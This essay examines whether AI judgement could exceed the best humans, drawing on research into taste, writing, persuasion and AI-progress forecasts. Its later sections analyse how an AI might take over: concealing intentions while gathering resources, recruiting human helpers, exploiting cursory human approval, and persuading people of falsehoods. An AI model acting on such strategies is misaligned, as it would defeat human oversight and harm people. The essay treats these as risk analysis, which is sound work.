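However, some of the noise behind the magic barrier is predictable, because Said and Bellogín count changes of mood and taste as noise for convenience. If the woman gives four stars when rested and three when tired, a system that knew how she had slept could predict every rating. The barrier therefore limits only a system that knows nothing except who is watching which film.

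Some people are also much easier to predict than others. On the film website Moviepilot, Said and Bellogín found that predicted ratings were typically off by about 29 points on a 100-point scale across all users. For the tenth of users who rated films within each genre most consistently, the error was about 12 points. Part of that difference may be trivial, since a person who gives nearly every film 80 is easy to predict.

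None of this shows how close human recommenders come to the limit. Michael Yeomans and colleagues tested that more directly in a 2019 study, where a recommender system was better than strangers, friends or family at predicting which jokes people would find funny. This counts against Smith's example, although nobody had picked the friends and relatives for their skill at recommending jokes.

Smith has better support on another part of choosing lunch, which is deciding when to stop trying new things. Suppose you have *n* meals left at a restaurant with an endless menu, and your scores for its dishes are spread evenly from 0 to 100. To enjoy the meals as much as possible in total, you should try something new unless your favourite so far scores above

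$$100\times\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+\sqrt{n}}$$

With ten meals left the threshold is 76, with two it is 59, and with one it is 50. The physicist Richard Feynman worked on this kind of problem in the 1970s. *Resolving Feynman's Restaurant Problem* (2026) proves that his solution was optimal and describes an experiment in which 2,520 people came very close to it, steadily lowering their threshold as they had fewer choices left. AI could gain very little over people in deciding when to stop looking, but predicting from the menu which dish you will like is a different skill.

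### Hume's critics

People enjoy many films they would not call good. In his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste", the philosopher David Hume proposed judging works by the joint verdict of qualified critics, which is a more demanding standard than enjoyment. A qualified critic has good sense, delicate perception, long practice, wide experience comparing works, and no prejudice.

Hume illustrated delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from the same barrel and say it is good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

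A machine could take a similar test. Editors could weaken one sentence in each of several hundred stories, then see whether the machine finds those sentences as reliably as good critics do. A language model would easily meet the requirements of practice and comparison, since it has read more than any critic. It might not meet the requirement of freedom from prejudice, because Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

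Hume also believed that beauty exists in the mind of the person contemplating a work, so his critics have to feel something. A machine could match all their verdicts without feeling anything, just as a laboratory can detect iron in wine without enjoying the wine. It would qualify as a critic only if the verdicts are all that matter.

On Hume's standard, a machine could have better taste than any individual critic by matching the critics' joint verdict more often, but not better taste than all of them together, because their joint verdict defines what is good. But Hume also took it as a sign of Homer's quality that readers still admired him after two thousand years. If a machine could predict which of this year's novels critics will admire in 2126, we might reasonably say it had better taste than all the critics of 2026.

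### When critics disagree

As with the research proposals, disagreement among critics limits how well any system can score. If eight in ten critics prefer the same story in each pair, a system can agree with a randomly chosen critic at most 80% of the time. Two randomly chosen critics will agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). So a score of 80% might look mediocre to someone who expected 100%, even though it is the best possible score and higher than the rate at which critics agree with each other.

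More generally, if two critics agree on a share *A* of the pairs, the most any system can score against a single critic is

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

Scoring a system against the majority verdict of a large panel removes this limit, but it also hides how divided the panel was.

### Blind comparisons of writing

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked people to compare AI and human writing without knowing which was which. They hired 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. Each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of celebrated authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by the author to be imitated. The writers then judged one another's work against the AI's,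 and 516 college-educated general readers also compared the human and AI passages.

The writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases, according to a second paper on the experiment, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026). General readers chose the AI's passage 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model.

The researchers next trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, at a median cost of $81 per author. This reversed the writers' verdict, and they now thought the AI's passage was better written about 60% of the time. General readers thought so 70% of the time. A program for detecting AI text had flagged 97% of the earlier passages but only 3% of the new ones, partly because the new ones had fewer clichés.

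The agreement statistics that Chakrabarty and colleagues report imply that two of the writers would have chosen the same passage about 84% of the time in this second round, and two general readers about 63%. By the formula above, a perfect system could match an individual writer at most 91% of the time and a general reader at most 76%. As Hume would have expected, trained readers therefore provide a much clearer standard than the public.

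These results show that AI can beat promising young writers at imitating someone else's style for a page, but not that it can beat the best writers at their own work. Readers who judged quality compared the AI's passage only with the young writer's, not with one by the author they were both imitating. Adding Han Kang's own passages to the comparison would be a much better test of whether AI can exceed the best human taste.

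Two other comparisons from 2026 also favoured AI, but both are weaker. 新京报's *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026) describes a Villanova University study that used three stories by people and three AI versions based on them. Darth Sahara (2026), in *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов*, reports that the 1,682 readers rated the AI stories as better and more engaging, especially when the researchers credited them to a person. Readers whose ratings depend on the credited author have the kind of prejudice that Hume wanted critics to avoid. The sample of three pairs is also small, and the AI had human stories to work from.

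The other was a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared short passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blog post about the quiz, points out that Claude had chosen the human passages and that some were not especially good. FlowingData (2026) notes that short, isolated passages don't have to stay coherent for long, and expects that people would do better on longer ones for now.

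### Is something missing?

In Experimental History's *Infinite midwit*, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni distinguishes objective intelligence, which solves problems with checkable answers, from subjective intelligence, which deals with vague questions such as how to live a good life. He argues that good writing needs both. AI has faultless grammar, he writes, but the inner light that makes prose live "has never come on", and the gap is as big as it was in 2022. He thinks developers can't close it by scaling, because "you can't minimize what you can't measure".

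The experiment with the 28 writers partly supports Mastroianni. They disliked what the ordinary models wrote but changed their verdict after GPT-4o was trained on a particular author's work, even though the model was no larger. The experiment also casts doubt on his claim about measurement. Nobody can say exactly what makes prose good, but trained readers' blind choices do measure whether a passage is good, and developers can train a model on those choices. The experiment is less relevant to his other complaint, that AI has no interesting ideas, because the instructions specified what should happen in each passage.

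Mastroianni says he developed his taste by boring his doctoral adviser for five years. His worst ideas bored the adviser at once, and the half-decent ones did so after a few hours. Eventually Mastroianni began to get bored before his adviser did. He insists that nobody could quantify this. But the adviser's reactions were expert feedback, and a model could learn from such reactions if somebody recorded them.

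Companies already collect judgements of taste. *Can Machines Learn Taste?* quotes a job advertisement from xAI that asked for "immediate recognition of 'cheap' vs. 'expensive' prose". In Asterisk's *Why We Like Things*, the literary scholar Leif Weatherby argues that language models have always learned from such judgements, including literary criticism and people's ratings of their answers. A model trained this way would learn the taste of the people who made the judgements. To exceed their taste, it would have to average out their mistakes or learn from something else, such as which books people reread.

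In *“Taste” Will Not Save You*, the blogger Philip Su (2026) expects taste to become less important, as happened with prompt engineering, the craft of wording requests to an AI model. Two years earlier, journalists had called prompt engineering the durable profession of the future, but models then improved so much that the wording mattered far less. Su also thinks many people use "taste" to mean whatever AI can't do yet, so its meaning changes each time AI gains a new ability.

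Su's comparison supports AI's prospects less than it seems to, because a programmer can run code to see whether a prompt worked, and taste has no such test. Su also accepts that a few people, such as Steve Jobs, have exceptional taste, and argues that nearly everyone else overrates their own. His claim is therefore compatible with the ceiling hypothesis, since AI could have better taste than almost every product manager without having better taste than Jobs.

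### Changing what people value

Critics can also teach people to enjoy new things. Many visitors mocked the first Impressionist exhibition in 1874, but crowds now queue to see the same painters' work. The few critics who defended the painters disagreed with most experts and poorly predicted what Parisians would enjoy that year, yet we now think those critics had better taste.

It is hard to say where the ceiling would be on this standard, because a critic who succeeds changes the standard. A film service could show someone nothing but thrillers until they wanted nothing else. Its predictions would become more accurate, but few people would say that its taste, or the viewer's, had improved. We could ask people who know both the old pleasure and the new one which they prefer, as John Stuart Mill suggested, but the service may have influenced their answer too.

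A system that talks to millions of people could change taste more than any critic has, without being a better judge. AI may already be changing taste in small ways. *But where does taste come from?* quotes a writer who read AI text every day for a year and was dismayed to find its cadence in their own prose. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers from their experiment after telling them which passages were by AI. Many lost confidence in their ability to recognise good writing, and some came to value writing for the writer's process and intentions instead of the quality of the text.

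### Who should decide

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025), the security specialist Bruce Schneier separates decisions about facts from decisions that people should keep for themselves. If AI were better at telling whether a tumour is cancerous, he would want AI to make that decision. But he sees no single right answer to what immigration policy should be, or to whether one neighbour's right to play music outweighs another's right to quiet. He suggests that machines might apply the rules people agree on and return the hard cases to people.

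Schneier's distinction is about authority, so it has little bearing on how good AI's judgement can become. An AI system might predict the effects of an immigration policy far better than any minister, and voters could still insist on choosing which effects they want. Their right to choose doesn't show that they choose well, since people can have the right to make a choice that someone else knows they will regret.

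## Could AI take over without better judgement than the best humans?

Suppose the ceiling hypothesis is true, and the best AI systems judge people and situations only as well as the best humans. Some writers would hardly need this reassurance, because they think even superior strategy would give an AI little extra power. Others would still worry about a takeover, because the AI would keep its advantages in speed, numbers and technical skill.

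### Long plans in a chaotic world

In a struggle with an AI, people would have AI on their side too. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman base their case on this in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They distinguish short-term AI, which produces work that people can check on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design, from long-term AI, which pursues plans over years. To take over, a long-term AI would have to be stronger than people equipped with every available short-term system. Barak and Edelman accept that somebody might build a long-term AI, but they doubt it would be much better than people at strategy. They argue that the world is so chaotic over long periods that even the cleverest planner can predict it no better than a rule of thumb.

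They imagine two companies. One has a human chief executive whose AI advisers must explain how each recommendation would improve something she can measure, such as market share. The other has an AI chief executive whose plan resembles a queen sacrifice in chess, which makes sense only to someone who can follow an enormous tree of moves and replies. The board would have to trust the plan blindly. In chess the tree stays valid because the rules never change, but in business a surprise in the second year can make the rest of the plan useless.

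Barak and Edelman also cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Men who ran companies with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and mayors about 0.6, compared with 1.2 for doctors. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, we would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, who score about three standard deviations above the mean. So the intelligence these tests measure is probably not what puts people in charge. The scores are weaker evidence about judgement, which the tests did not measure and which leaders may have plenty of.

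Long plans are also hard to learn. If each step of a plan has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a ten-step plan avoids every dead end 60% of the time, but a 100-step plan only 0.6% of the time. A system rewarded only for final success would hardly ever get useful feedback on the longer plan.

But chaos limits the defenders' foresight as much as the attacker's. One reader of the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so the argument would have to rule out every such strategy. The AI also might not need a long plan, because it could keep reassessing its situation and take opportunities as they arose.

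The point about tools is harder to dismiss, but it assumes people can trust the tools. If the short-term systems are built by the same developer as the AI they are supposed to stop, they may share its flaws.

### What thinking cannot supply

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* that chess has misled people about what computing power can do. He writes that most important tasks depend on knowledge that comes from trying things in the world. Thomas Edison, for example, tried 1,600 materials while looking for a good light-bulb filament. Lee also argues that a physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks will not become superhuman by reading 200.

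Much useful knowledge is in private databases and the heads of millions of employees rather than in textbooks. For this reason, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners would fail. Lee expects arms makers, who know most about making weapons, to keep that knowledge from a rogue AI.

Lee raised the problem of trial and error with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* includes a scenario in which an AI secretly builds swarms of tiny weapons. Bostrom replied that a more intelligent designer could choose a structure that works even if some measurements are slightly wrong, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them. That is a reasonable answer for engineering, where the ceiling hypothesis sets no limit on AI. It is less useful for dealing with an army or a parliament, which no designer can make predictable.

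Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed a more general way to think about this in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggested asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more gets done when intelligence increases and everything else stays the same. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, put a similar idea into an economic model. Output *Y* depends on a physical input *P*, such as machines and hands, and on intelligence *I*:

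$$Y=\big[\tau P^{\rho}+(1-\tau)I^{\rho}\big]^{1/\rho}$$

Here *τ* is the weight of the physical input, and *ρ* measures how easily one input can replace the other. Let *τ* be one half and keep *P* at 1 while intelligence grows:

| Intelligence | Output if hard to substitute (*ρ* = −1) | Output if easy to substitute (*ρ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 266 |

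In the middle column, intelligence and physical inputs are each of little use without the other, and even unlimited intelligence only doubles output. Kording and Marinescu think the real economy is closer to this case. They cite estimates that research productivity falls by 8% to 10% a year, and that computers and communications technology added no more than one percentage point to annual growth at their peak.

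If they are right, the returns to intelligence level off whether it comes from better judgement or from a million extra copies, so an AI's advantage in numbers would be worth less too. But the calculation holds physical inputs fixed, and an aggressor would try to seize more of them. Doubling the output of the same factories would also be an enormous advantage in a war, even if it fell short of explosive economic growth.

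### Does intelligence bring power?

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether we should expect the more intelligent side to win at all. She points out that elephants do not rule gnats, and that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence.

Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes his power to the discoveries and institutions of his society. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

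This is a good argument against takeover by a lone genius, but it suggests that a ceiling on individual judgement offers limited protection. If people became powerful by sharing what they knew, a large number of AI systems might do the same without any of them having better judgement than a person. Grace thinks AI would probably be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing recorded knowledge. She thinks much depends on how much thinking the systems can do in total. Systems that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over, in her view, but systems that matched a million human civilisations probably could.

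The blogger titotal, who disputed the falling-apple example, expects developers to build an AI that doesn't want to kill or enslave everyone before they build one that could, because conquering the world is very hard and all complex software has flaws. In titotal's view, an AI that wanted control but couldn't win would try and fail, and people would respond with tighter security and more safety research, making the next attempt harder.

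If AI judgement can't exceed that of the best humans, warning shots are more likely, because an AI may misjudge its chances and rebel too early. But the warnings help only if defences improve faster than AI does. As one critic replied to titotal, if an AI fails to destroy the world, people will build a more capable one.

### Chess with pieces missing

Chess players have long evened out games by removing some of the stronger player's pieces, which allows a rough comparison of skill and resources. titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, describes playing Stockfish this way. On the Elo scale, a player's expected score is

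$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_{\text{opponent}}-R_{\text{player}})/400}}$$

Titotal estimated their own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549, which gives an expected score of about one in 1.3 million. Missing pieces changed that a great deal:

| What Stockfish played without | titotal's approximate win rate |
|---|---|
| A queen | 90% |
| Two bishops | 50% |
| A rook | 2% |
| A knight | No wins in a few games |

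These are small samples, with only ten games at queen odds. Titotal tried to avoid blunders and trade pieces whenever possible. By the usual piece values, titotal started with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. After both sides had lost all their bishops and knights, the lead would be 27 to 18, or 50%, and the opponent would have far fewer pieces to set traps with. The side with more resources can therefore benefit from making a fight simpler and cruder, as people might do by cutting the power to a data centre.

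But Stockfish is poorly suited to this test, because it chooses its moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly. A player who is a queen down against a perfect opponent has already lost. Developers have since adapted Leela Chess Zero to play with missing pieces against people. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* explains that developers trained one such program using a model of how people play, so it learned to exploit people's mistakes.

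In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman reports that a person now needs to be close to international master strength to break even in fast games against a program playing without its queen. At the Jerusalem tournament, strong club players and masters had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, against a program that gave up a rook and played at blitz speed. The program won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. Everyone who beat it played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish.

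In blitz, the program beat nearly everyone despite an even larger handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 games in which the program gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters failed, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, succeeded, with an overall score of 20 to 14.

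People do better with more time. At knight odds, the grandmaster Awonder Liang won one game, lost six and drew seven, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Benjamin, a lower-rated grandmaster, then won a slower eight-game match at the same odds, as Kaufman acknowledged in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). Online results may also overstate the programs' strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning move on to a harder handicap, and that others copy the program's fast pace and play worse than usual.

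In handicap games, knowing how people go wrong mattered more than examining more positions. *Search-contempt* (2025) found that earlier versions improved as they searched more, but only up to a point. Beyond that, they began to play like ordinary engines and got worse. A search method better suited to handicap games gained about 150 rating points against people online.

The evidence so far shows what superior skill can do, but under the ceiling hypothesis the AI would have no advantage in judgement. It could still have more time to think. Kaufman estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points near master level, so a master who starts without a knight against an equal can expect to score about 0.3%. His results also suggest that 90 minutes instead of three is worth about 600 points to a strong player at rook odds. If that advantage carried over to the master without a knight, it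 would raise the expected score to 9%. Adding the two figures is crude, but it shows that time can make up for a good part of a material deficit without any improvement in judgement.

Chess differs from a real conflict in several ways, some of which favour the AI. Titotal notes that real conflicts involve secrets, new technology and betrayal, which would help the more intelligent side. An AI could hide its intentions while it gathered resources, and some people might help it, whereas in chess both players know the game has begun and pieces cannot change sides.

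Other differences favour people. Their initial advantage could be much greater than a queen, and titotal points out that an AI would find it hard to outthink a missile heading for its servers. The chess programs also had plenty of games to learn human mistakes from, but there are no examples of a successful AI takeover to learn from. The organisers also ruled out computer help. A grandmaster with an extra knight and a copy of Stockfish would almost certainly win, which illustrates Barak and Edelman's point about tools.

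### Speed, copies and coordination

An AI that thought 50 times faster than a person could spend the equivalent of seven weeks considering a crisis that lasted a day. It wouldn't need better judgement to benefit, since most people decide better when they have time to check facts and compare options. But thinking faster wouldn't make a factory build faster or a minister return a call sooner. People could also defend themselves with fast AI, although they would lose much of the benefit if a person had to approve every action.

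Copying gives AI a different advantage. An excellent general can be in only one place, but developers with enough chips could run the same excellent AI in 100,000 places at once. Grace's figure for the Manhattan Project gives a sense of what that many minds can do. The main weakness is that copies share their errors, like the builders who all forgot the permit fees. If one copy misjudges how a government will react, the others probably will too.

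Making many attempts is most useful when failures have minor consequences. A program can try thousands of ways into a computer system, and one success may be enough. In 2026, AI agents from several developers entered outside companies' computer systems during tests. Those incidents showed persistence and many attempts, but not superior judgement.

Copies might also be better than people at keeping secrets. If ten human conspirators each have a 5% chance of giving the plot away, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Copies of one AI wouldn't have rival ambitions or reveal secrets when drunk, though developers might be able to read their messages. But not all AI systems would be copies of one another. Titotal argues that AIs with different goals would be enemies, and that each might rebel early for fear of a more powerful rival.

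AI could also have the advantages of shared memory and wide knowledge without better judgement than the best humans. One copy can pass its notes to every other copy, though for now the notes contain only what somebody thought to write down. A system that knows chemistry, tax law and Amharic can notice connections that a committee of specialists would miss.

Lee expected private knowledge to keep AI specialised, so that rocket companies would own the best AI for designing rockets. Titotal made a similar prediction, pointing out that the best triathlete would lose a relay to a champion swimmer, cyclist and runner. General models have since become good at many subjects, which is evidence against both predictions. But they still lack the private knowledge that Lee and Hayek had in mind, unless companies share it or the models steal it.

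Technical skill is the most dangerous advantage on this list, because the ceiling hypothesis puts no limit on it. An AI with only ordinary political judgement might design a deadly virus, but replacing the people it killed would be harder. As long as the AI needs people to mine minerals and make chips, a virus that killed most people would probably destroy the AI as well. To gain lasting control, it would need either robots that could do that work or people willing to keep doing it.

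### Can AI talk people into it?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Barak and Edelman were also sceptical, noting that being much more intelligent than a dog hardly helps you persuade it to give up a bone.

AI is already very good at changing opinions. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a study with 900 participants in which GPT-4 had a 64.4% success rate in debates when given personal information about its opponents. Those opponents weren't trained persuaders, but *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites experiments in which AI was more persuasive than people with a financial incentive to persuade. It was also more persuasive than political consultants, who persuade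 people for a living and so have the kind of training that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

However, people's opinions are a poor guide to their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults for about seven minutes about causes such as nuclear disarmament. Participants could then sign a real petition with their name and email address. Those the AI had tried to persuade were more likely to sign than those who had discussed a neutral topic with it, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

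The ways of arguing that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and approach, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was only 0.05. Facts changed opinions, but an approach based on facts was the least effective of eight at getting people to sign. So the experiments in which AI was better than consultants at changing opinions don't show that it would also be better at getting people to act.

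The petition results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction either. Signing a petition takes almost no effort, and the AI had most of its effect on people who already supported the cause. Hackenburg and colleagues also didn't compare the AI with human persuaders, though its effects were at least as large as those in many earlier studies of face-to-face canvassing.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) comes closer to the harmful case, because its AI persuaders sometimes argued for false answers. In the first trials, they persuaded people 82% of the time when arguing for the truth and 60% when arguing for a falsehood. In the final trials, the figures were 81% and 78%. People were poor at resisting a confident falsehood, but accepting a wrong answer in an experiment is very different from handing over a password or betraying an employer.

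AI now seems better than trained people at changing opinions, but the prediction about people acting against their own interests is still largely untested. To take over, AI might not need to be more persuasive than a skilled con artist, because it could talk to far more people. If one person in 10,000 would agree to help, approaching 30,000 would give it a 95% chance of finding at least one.

But some of the others would call the police. If each person agrees to help with probability *p* and reports the approach with probability *r*, the chance of recruiting someone before anyone reports it is

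$$\frac{p}{p+r}$$

If one person in 10,000 would help the AI and one in 100 would report it, that chance is only about 1%, however many people the AI can talk to. An email fraudster can put up with reports because they rarely lead to an arrest. An AI planning a takeover might lose everything after the first report, so it would have to choose its helpers well. A ceiling on judgement would be a real obstacle here, as in Yudkowsky's protein scenario.

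### Power that people hand over

An AI wouldn't need to recruit anyone in secret if people had already put it in charge. Companies and governments may hand over decisions because AI is cheaper or faster, even if its judgement is no better than the best human's. The AI would only have to do as well as whoever has the job now, and few organisations employ the people with the best judgement.

Grace expects distrust to slow this down. An employer who can't tell what an AI values has good reason to prefer a slightly less capable person with ordinary tools. Narayanan and Kapoor also think safety concerns will slow adoption, which may take decades in some fields. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly.

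Barak and Edelman imagine a human chief executive who keeps control by checking her advisers' explanations. That works for a few large decisions a week, but if AI sent her 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, she would have 29 seconds for each. She could check a sample or hire more people, but a rival that let its AI act alone would still respond faster. After a few years of success, she might approve everything without reading it.

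The ceiling hypothesis gives her one reason to resist, because there is less reason to let an AI set the company's direction if it is no better at strategy. It gives her much less reason to keep people in charge of payments, logistics or computer security, where speed and technical skill matter more. A government could likewise make every decision about war and peace itself but depend on AI for the communications, factories and weapons needed to carry those decisions out. If the AI systems then stopped obeying, their judgement might matter less than whether anyone could still do the work without them.

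## How would a ceiling on judgement change the numbers in forecasts?

A ceiling on judgement could slow AI progress by limiting how well AI systems choose which research to do. It could also make a takeover less likely by limiting how well they plan one. Published forecasts include enough detail to estimate both effects roughly, and both are smaller than one might expect.

### How taste enters a model of AI progress

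AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI far surpasses people within a few years. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how better AI could speed up AI research. In the model, AI first takes over all the coding at a leading company, then matches the best human researcher in research taste, which in the model also covers how much a researcher learns from each experiment. After that, AI research continues without human researchers.

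The pace of research depends on taste *T* and on how much experimental work gets done, *X*:

$$\text{research effort}=T\times X,\qquad X=\big[\alpha\,C^{0.65\rho}+(1-\alpha)\,L^{0.5\rho}\big]^{1/\rho}$$

*C* is the computing power available for experiments, *L* is the combined coding labour of people and AI, and *α* sets the weight of each. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 reflect diminishing returns, since twice as many programmers do not get twice as much done. The modellers' central value for *ρ* is −0.155. Because *ρ* is negative, extra coding can only partly make up for a shortage of chips. The modellers are very unsure how much even unlimited coding labour would speed up research, with a 90% range from twofold to about 200-fold.

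Research effort then improves the software. Let *S* be software efficiency, meaning how much capability developers get from a given amount of training computation:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=S^{1-\beta}\times\text{research effort}$$

Here *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 1, researchers must double their effort each time *S* doubles to keep *S* growing at the same percentage rate.

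### If taste stopped at the best researcher

In the model, human research taste follows a lognormal curve, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The 99.9th-percentile researcher is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median and gets 3.70 times as much value from each experiment. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by

$$3.70^{1/3.09}\approx 1.53$$

Extending the curve gives the taste of an AI system above the human range. The last column shows what happens if the ceiling hypothesis is true and the limit is at the 99.9th percentile:

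| Standard deviations above the median researcher | Taste without a ceiling | Taste with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.3 (90th percentile) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 3.1 (99.9th percentile) | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 12.7 | 3.7 |
| 9.3 | 51 | 3.7 |

With the ceiling, an AI system that would otherwise have been six standard deviations above the median loses about 70% of its taste. Research effort is taste times experimental work, so the company loses the same share of its research effort, and its software improves 3.4 times more slowly at that point.

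The company can make up the loss with more chips. If coding labour is so plentiful that only computing power limits the experiments, *X* grows as *C*<sup>0.65</sup>, and the company needs about 6.7 times as much computing power to multiply its research effort by 3.4. If computing power grows by 180% a year, that takes a little under two years. So a ceiling would substantially delay progress without stopping it.

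The result also depends on whom we count as the best. A 99.9th-percentile researcher is only the best in a thousand, while the ceiling hypothesis is about the best people anywhere. On the same curve, the best researcher in a million has about 7.5 times the median researcher's taste. If the ceiling is at that level, it reduces the taste of the AI at six standard deviations by only about 40%.

### The feedback loop

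The fastest takeoffs in the model usually involve what AI Futures Project calls a "taste-only singularity". Once AI does all the research, better taste leads to better AI, which has even better taste. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before, even without more chips or better coding.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, as in the group's earlier AI 2027 model, ten doublings take about 1.6 years. In the newer model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, and ten take 13 years. Growth in computing power would shorten both periods. Doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations that used the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the modellers.

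The ceiling hypothesis would reduce the 38% chance of a taste-only singularity to almost nothing, because the loop starts when AI matches the best human researcher, and there would be hardly any taste left to gain. Someone who gives the hypothesis a 30% chance should therefore lower the 38% to about 27%. The effect on takeoff as a whole is smaller, because most simulations had no taste-only singularity anyway, and in the median simulation AI still went from automating all coding to superintelligence in about five years.

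The modellers included limits to intelligence, and they estimated how quickly AI taste improves from how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on other measures. But the speed of that progress is weak evidence about whether there is a ceiling at the top of the human range.

A ceiling also changes which milestones make sense to forecast. To count as "artificial superintelligence" in the model, AI must lead the best humans by at least twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the ceiling hypothesis is true, AI may never meet that definition, however dangerous it becomes. An earlier milestone, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", requires only that AI be at least as good as the top experts at virtually everything. The hypothesis allows AI to match the top experts, so it gives little reason to doubt that AI will reach this milestone.

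### Forecasts since the model came out

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives three separate forecasts of when AI could replace all of a leading company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. They assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down.

The modellers had also looked at early results from a new test of research taste. Claude Opus 5 was about level with human experts on tasks with checkable answers, although it had scored near chance at predicting which safety proposals researchers prefer. AI Futures Project reports that Lifland responded by raising the top researcher's advantage over the median from 3.7 to 4, and by making AI taste improve faster. The first change gives the AI at six standard deviations above the median 14.8 times the median researcher's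 taste, up from 12.7. The modellers also began to account for the time needed to train a new model after researchers improve the software, which slowed the forecast takeoff somewhat.

A larger change came in November, after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

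This evidence has little bearing on the ceiling. AI can double the pace of research by writing code and running experiments at all hours, even if its taste is no better than a good researcher's. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Someone who already expected AI to hit a ceiling before superintelligence has no reason to change their mind. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments caused part of the acceleration.

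*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the feedback loop into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He also thinks a doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power makes extra labour nearly useless, though the shortage could still become a serious constraint later. A ceiling on taste would weaken the first link once AI matched the best researchers, but would not eliminate it, because labour also grows when AI gets cheaper or faster.

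One variant of the model comes close to testing the effect of weaker taste. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, divides research taste into two skills. The first is knowing which improvements in small experiments will carry over to full-sized models, which AI can practise because developers can check the results. The second is knowing whether a better score means anything of real value, which is much harder to check. In the original model, taste rises by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If the second skill rises by only half a standard deviation, the forecast date for AI matching top experts moves from June 2027 to February 2029.

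So even if AI learns the less checkable kind of taste six times more slowly, the delay is about 20 months. This models slow learning rather than a ceiling, but it suggests how large a ceiling's effect could be. The delay is also smaller than the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates in August, which had nothing to do with a ceiling.

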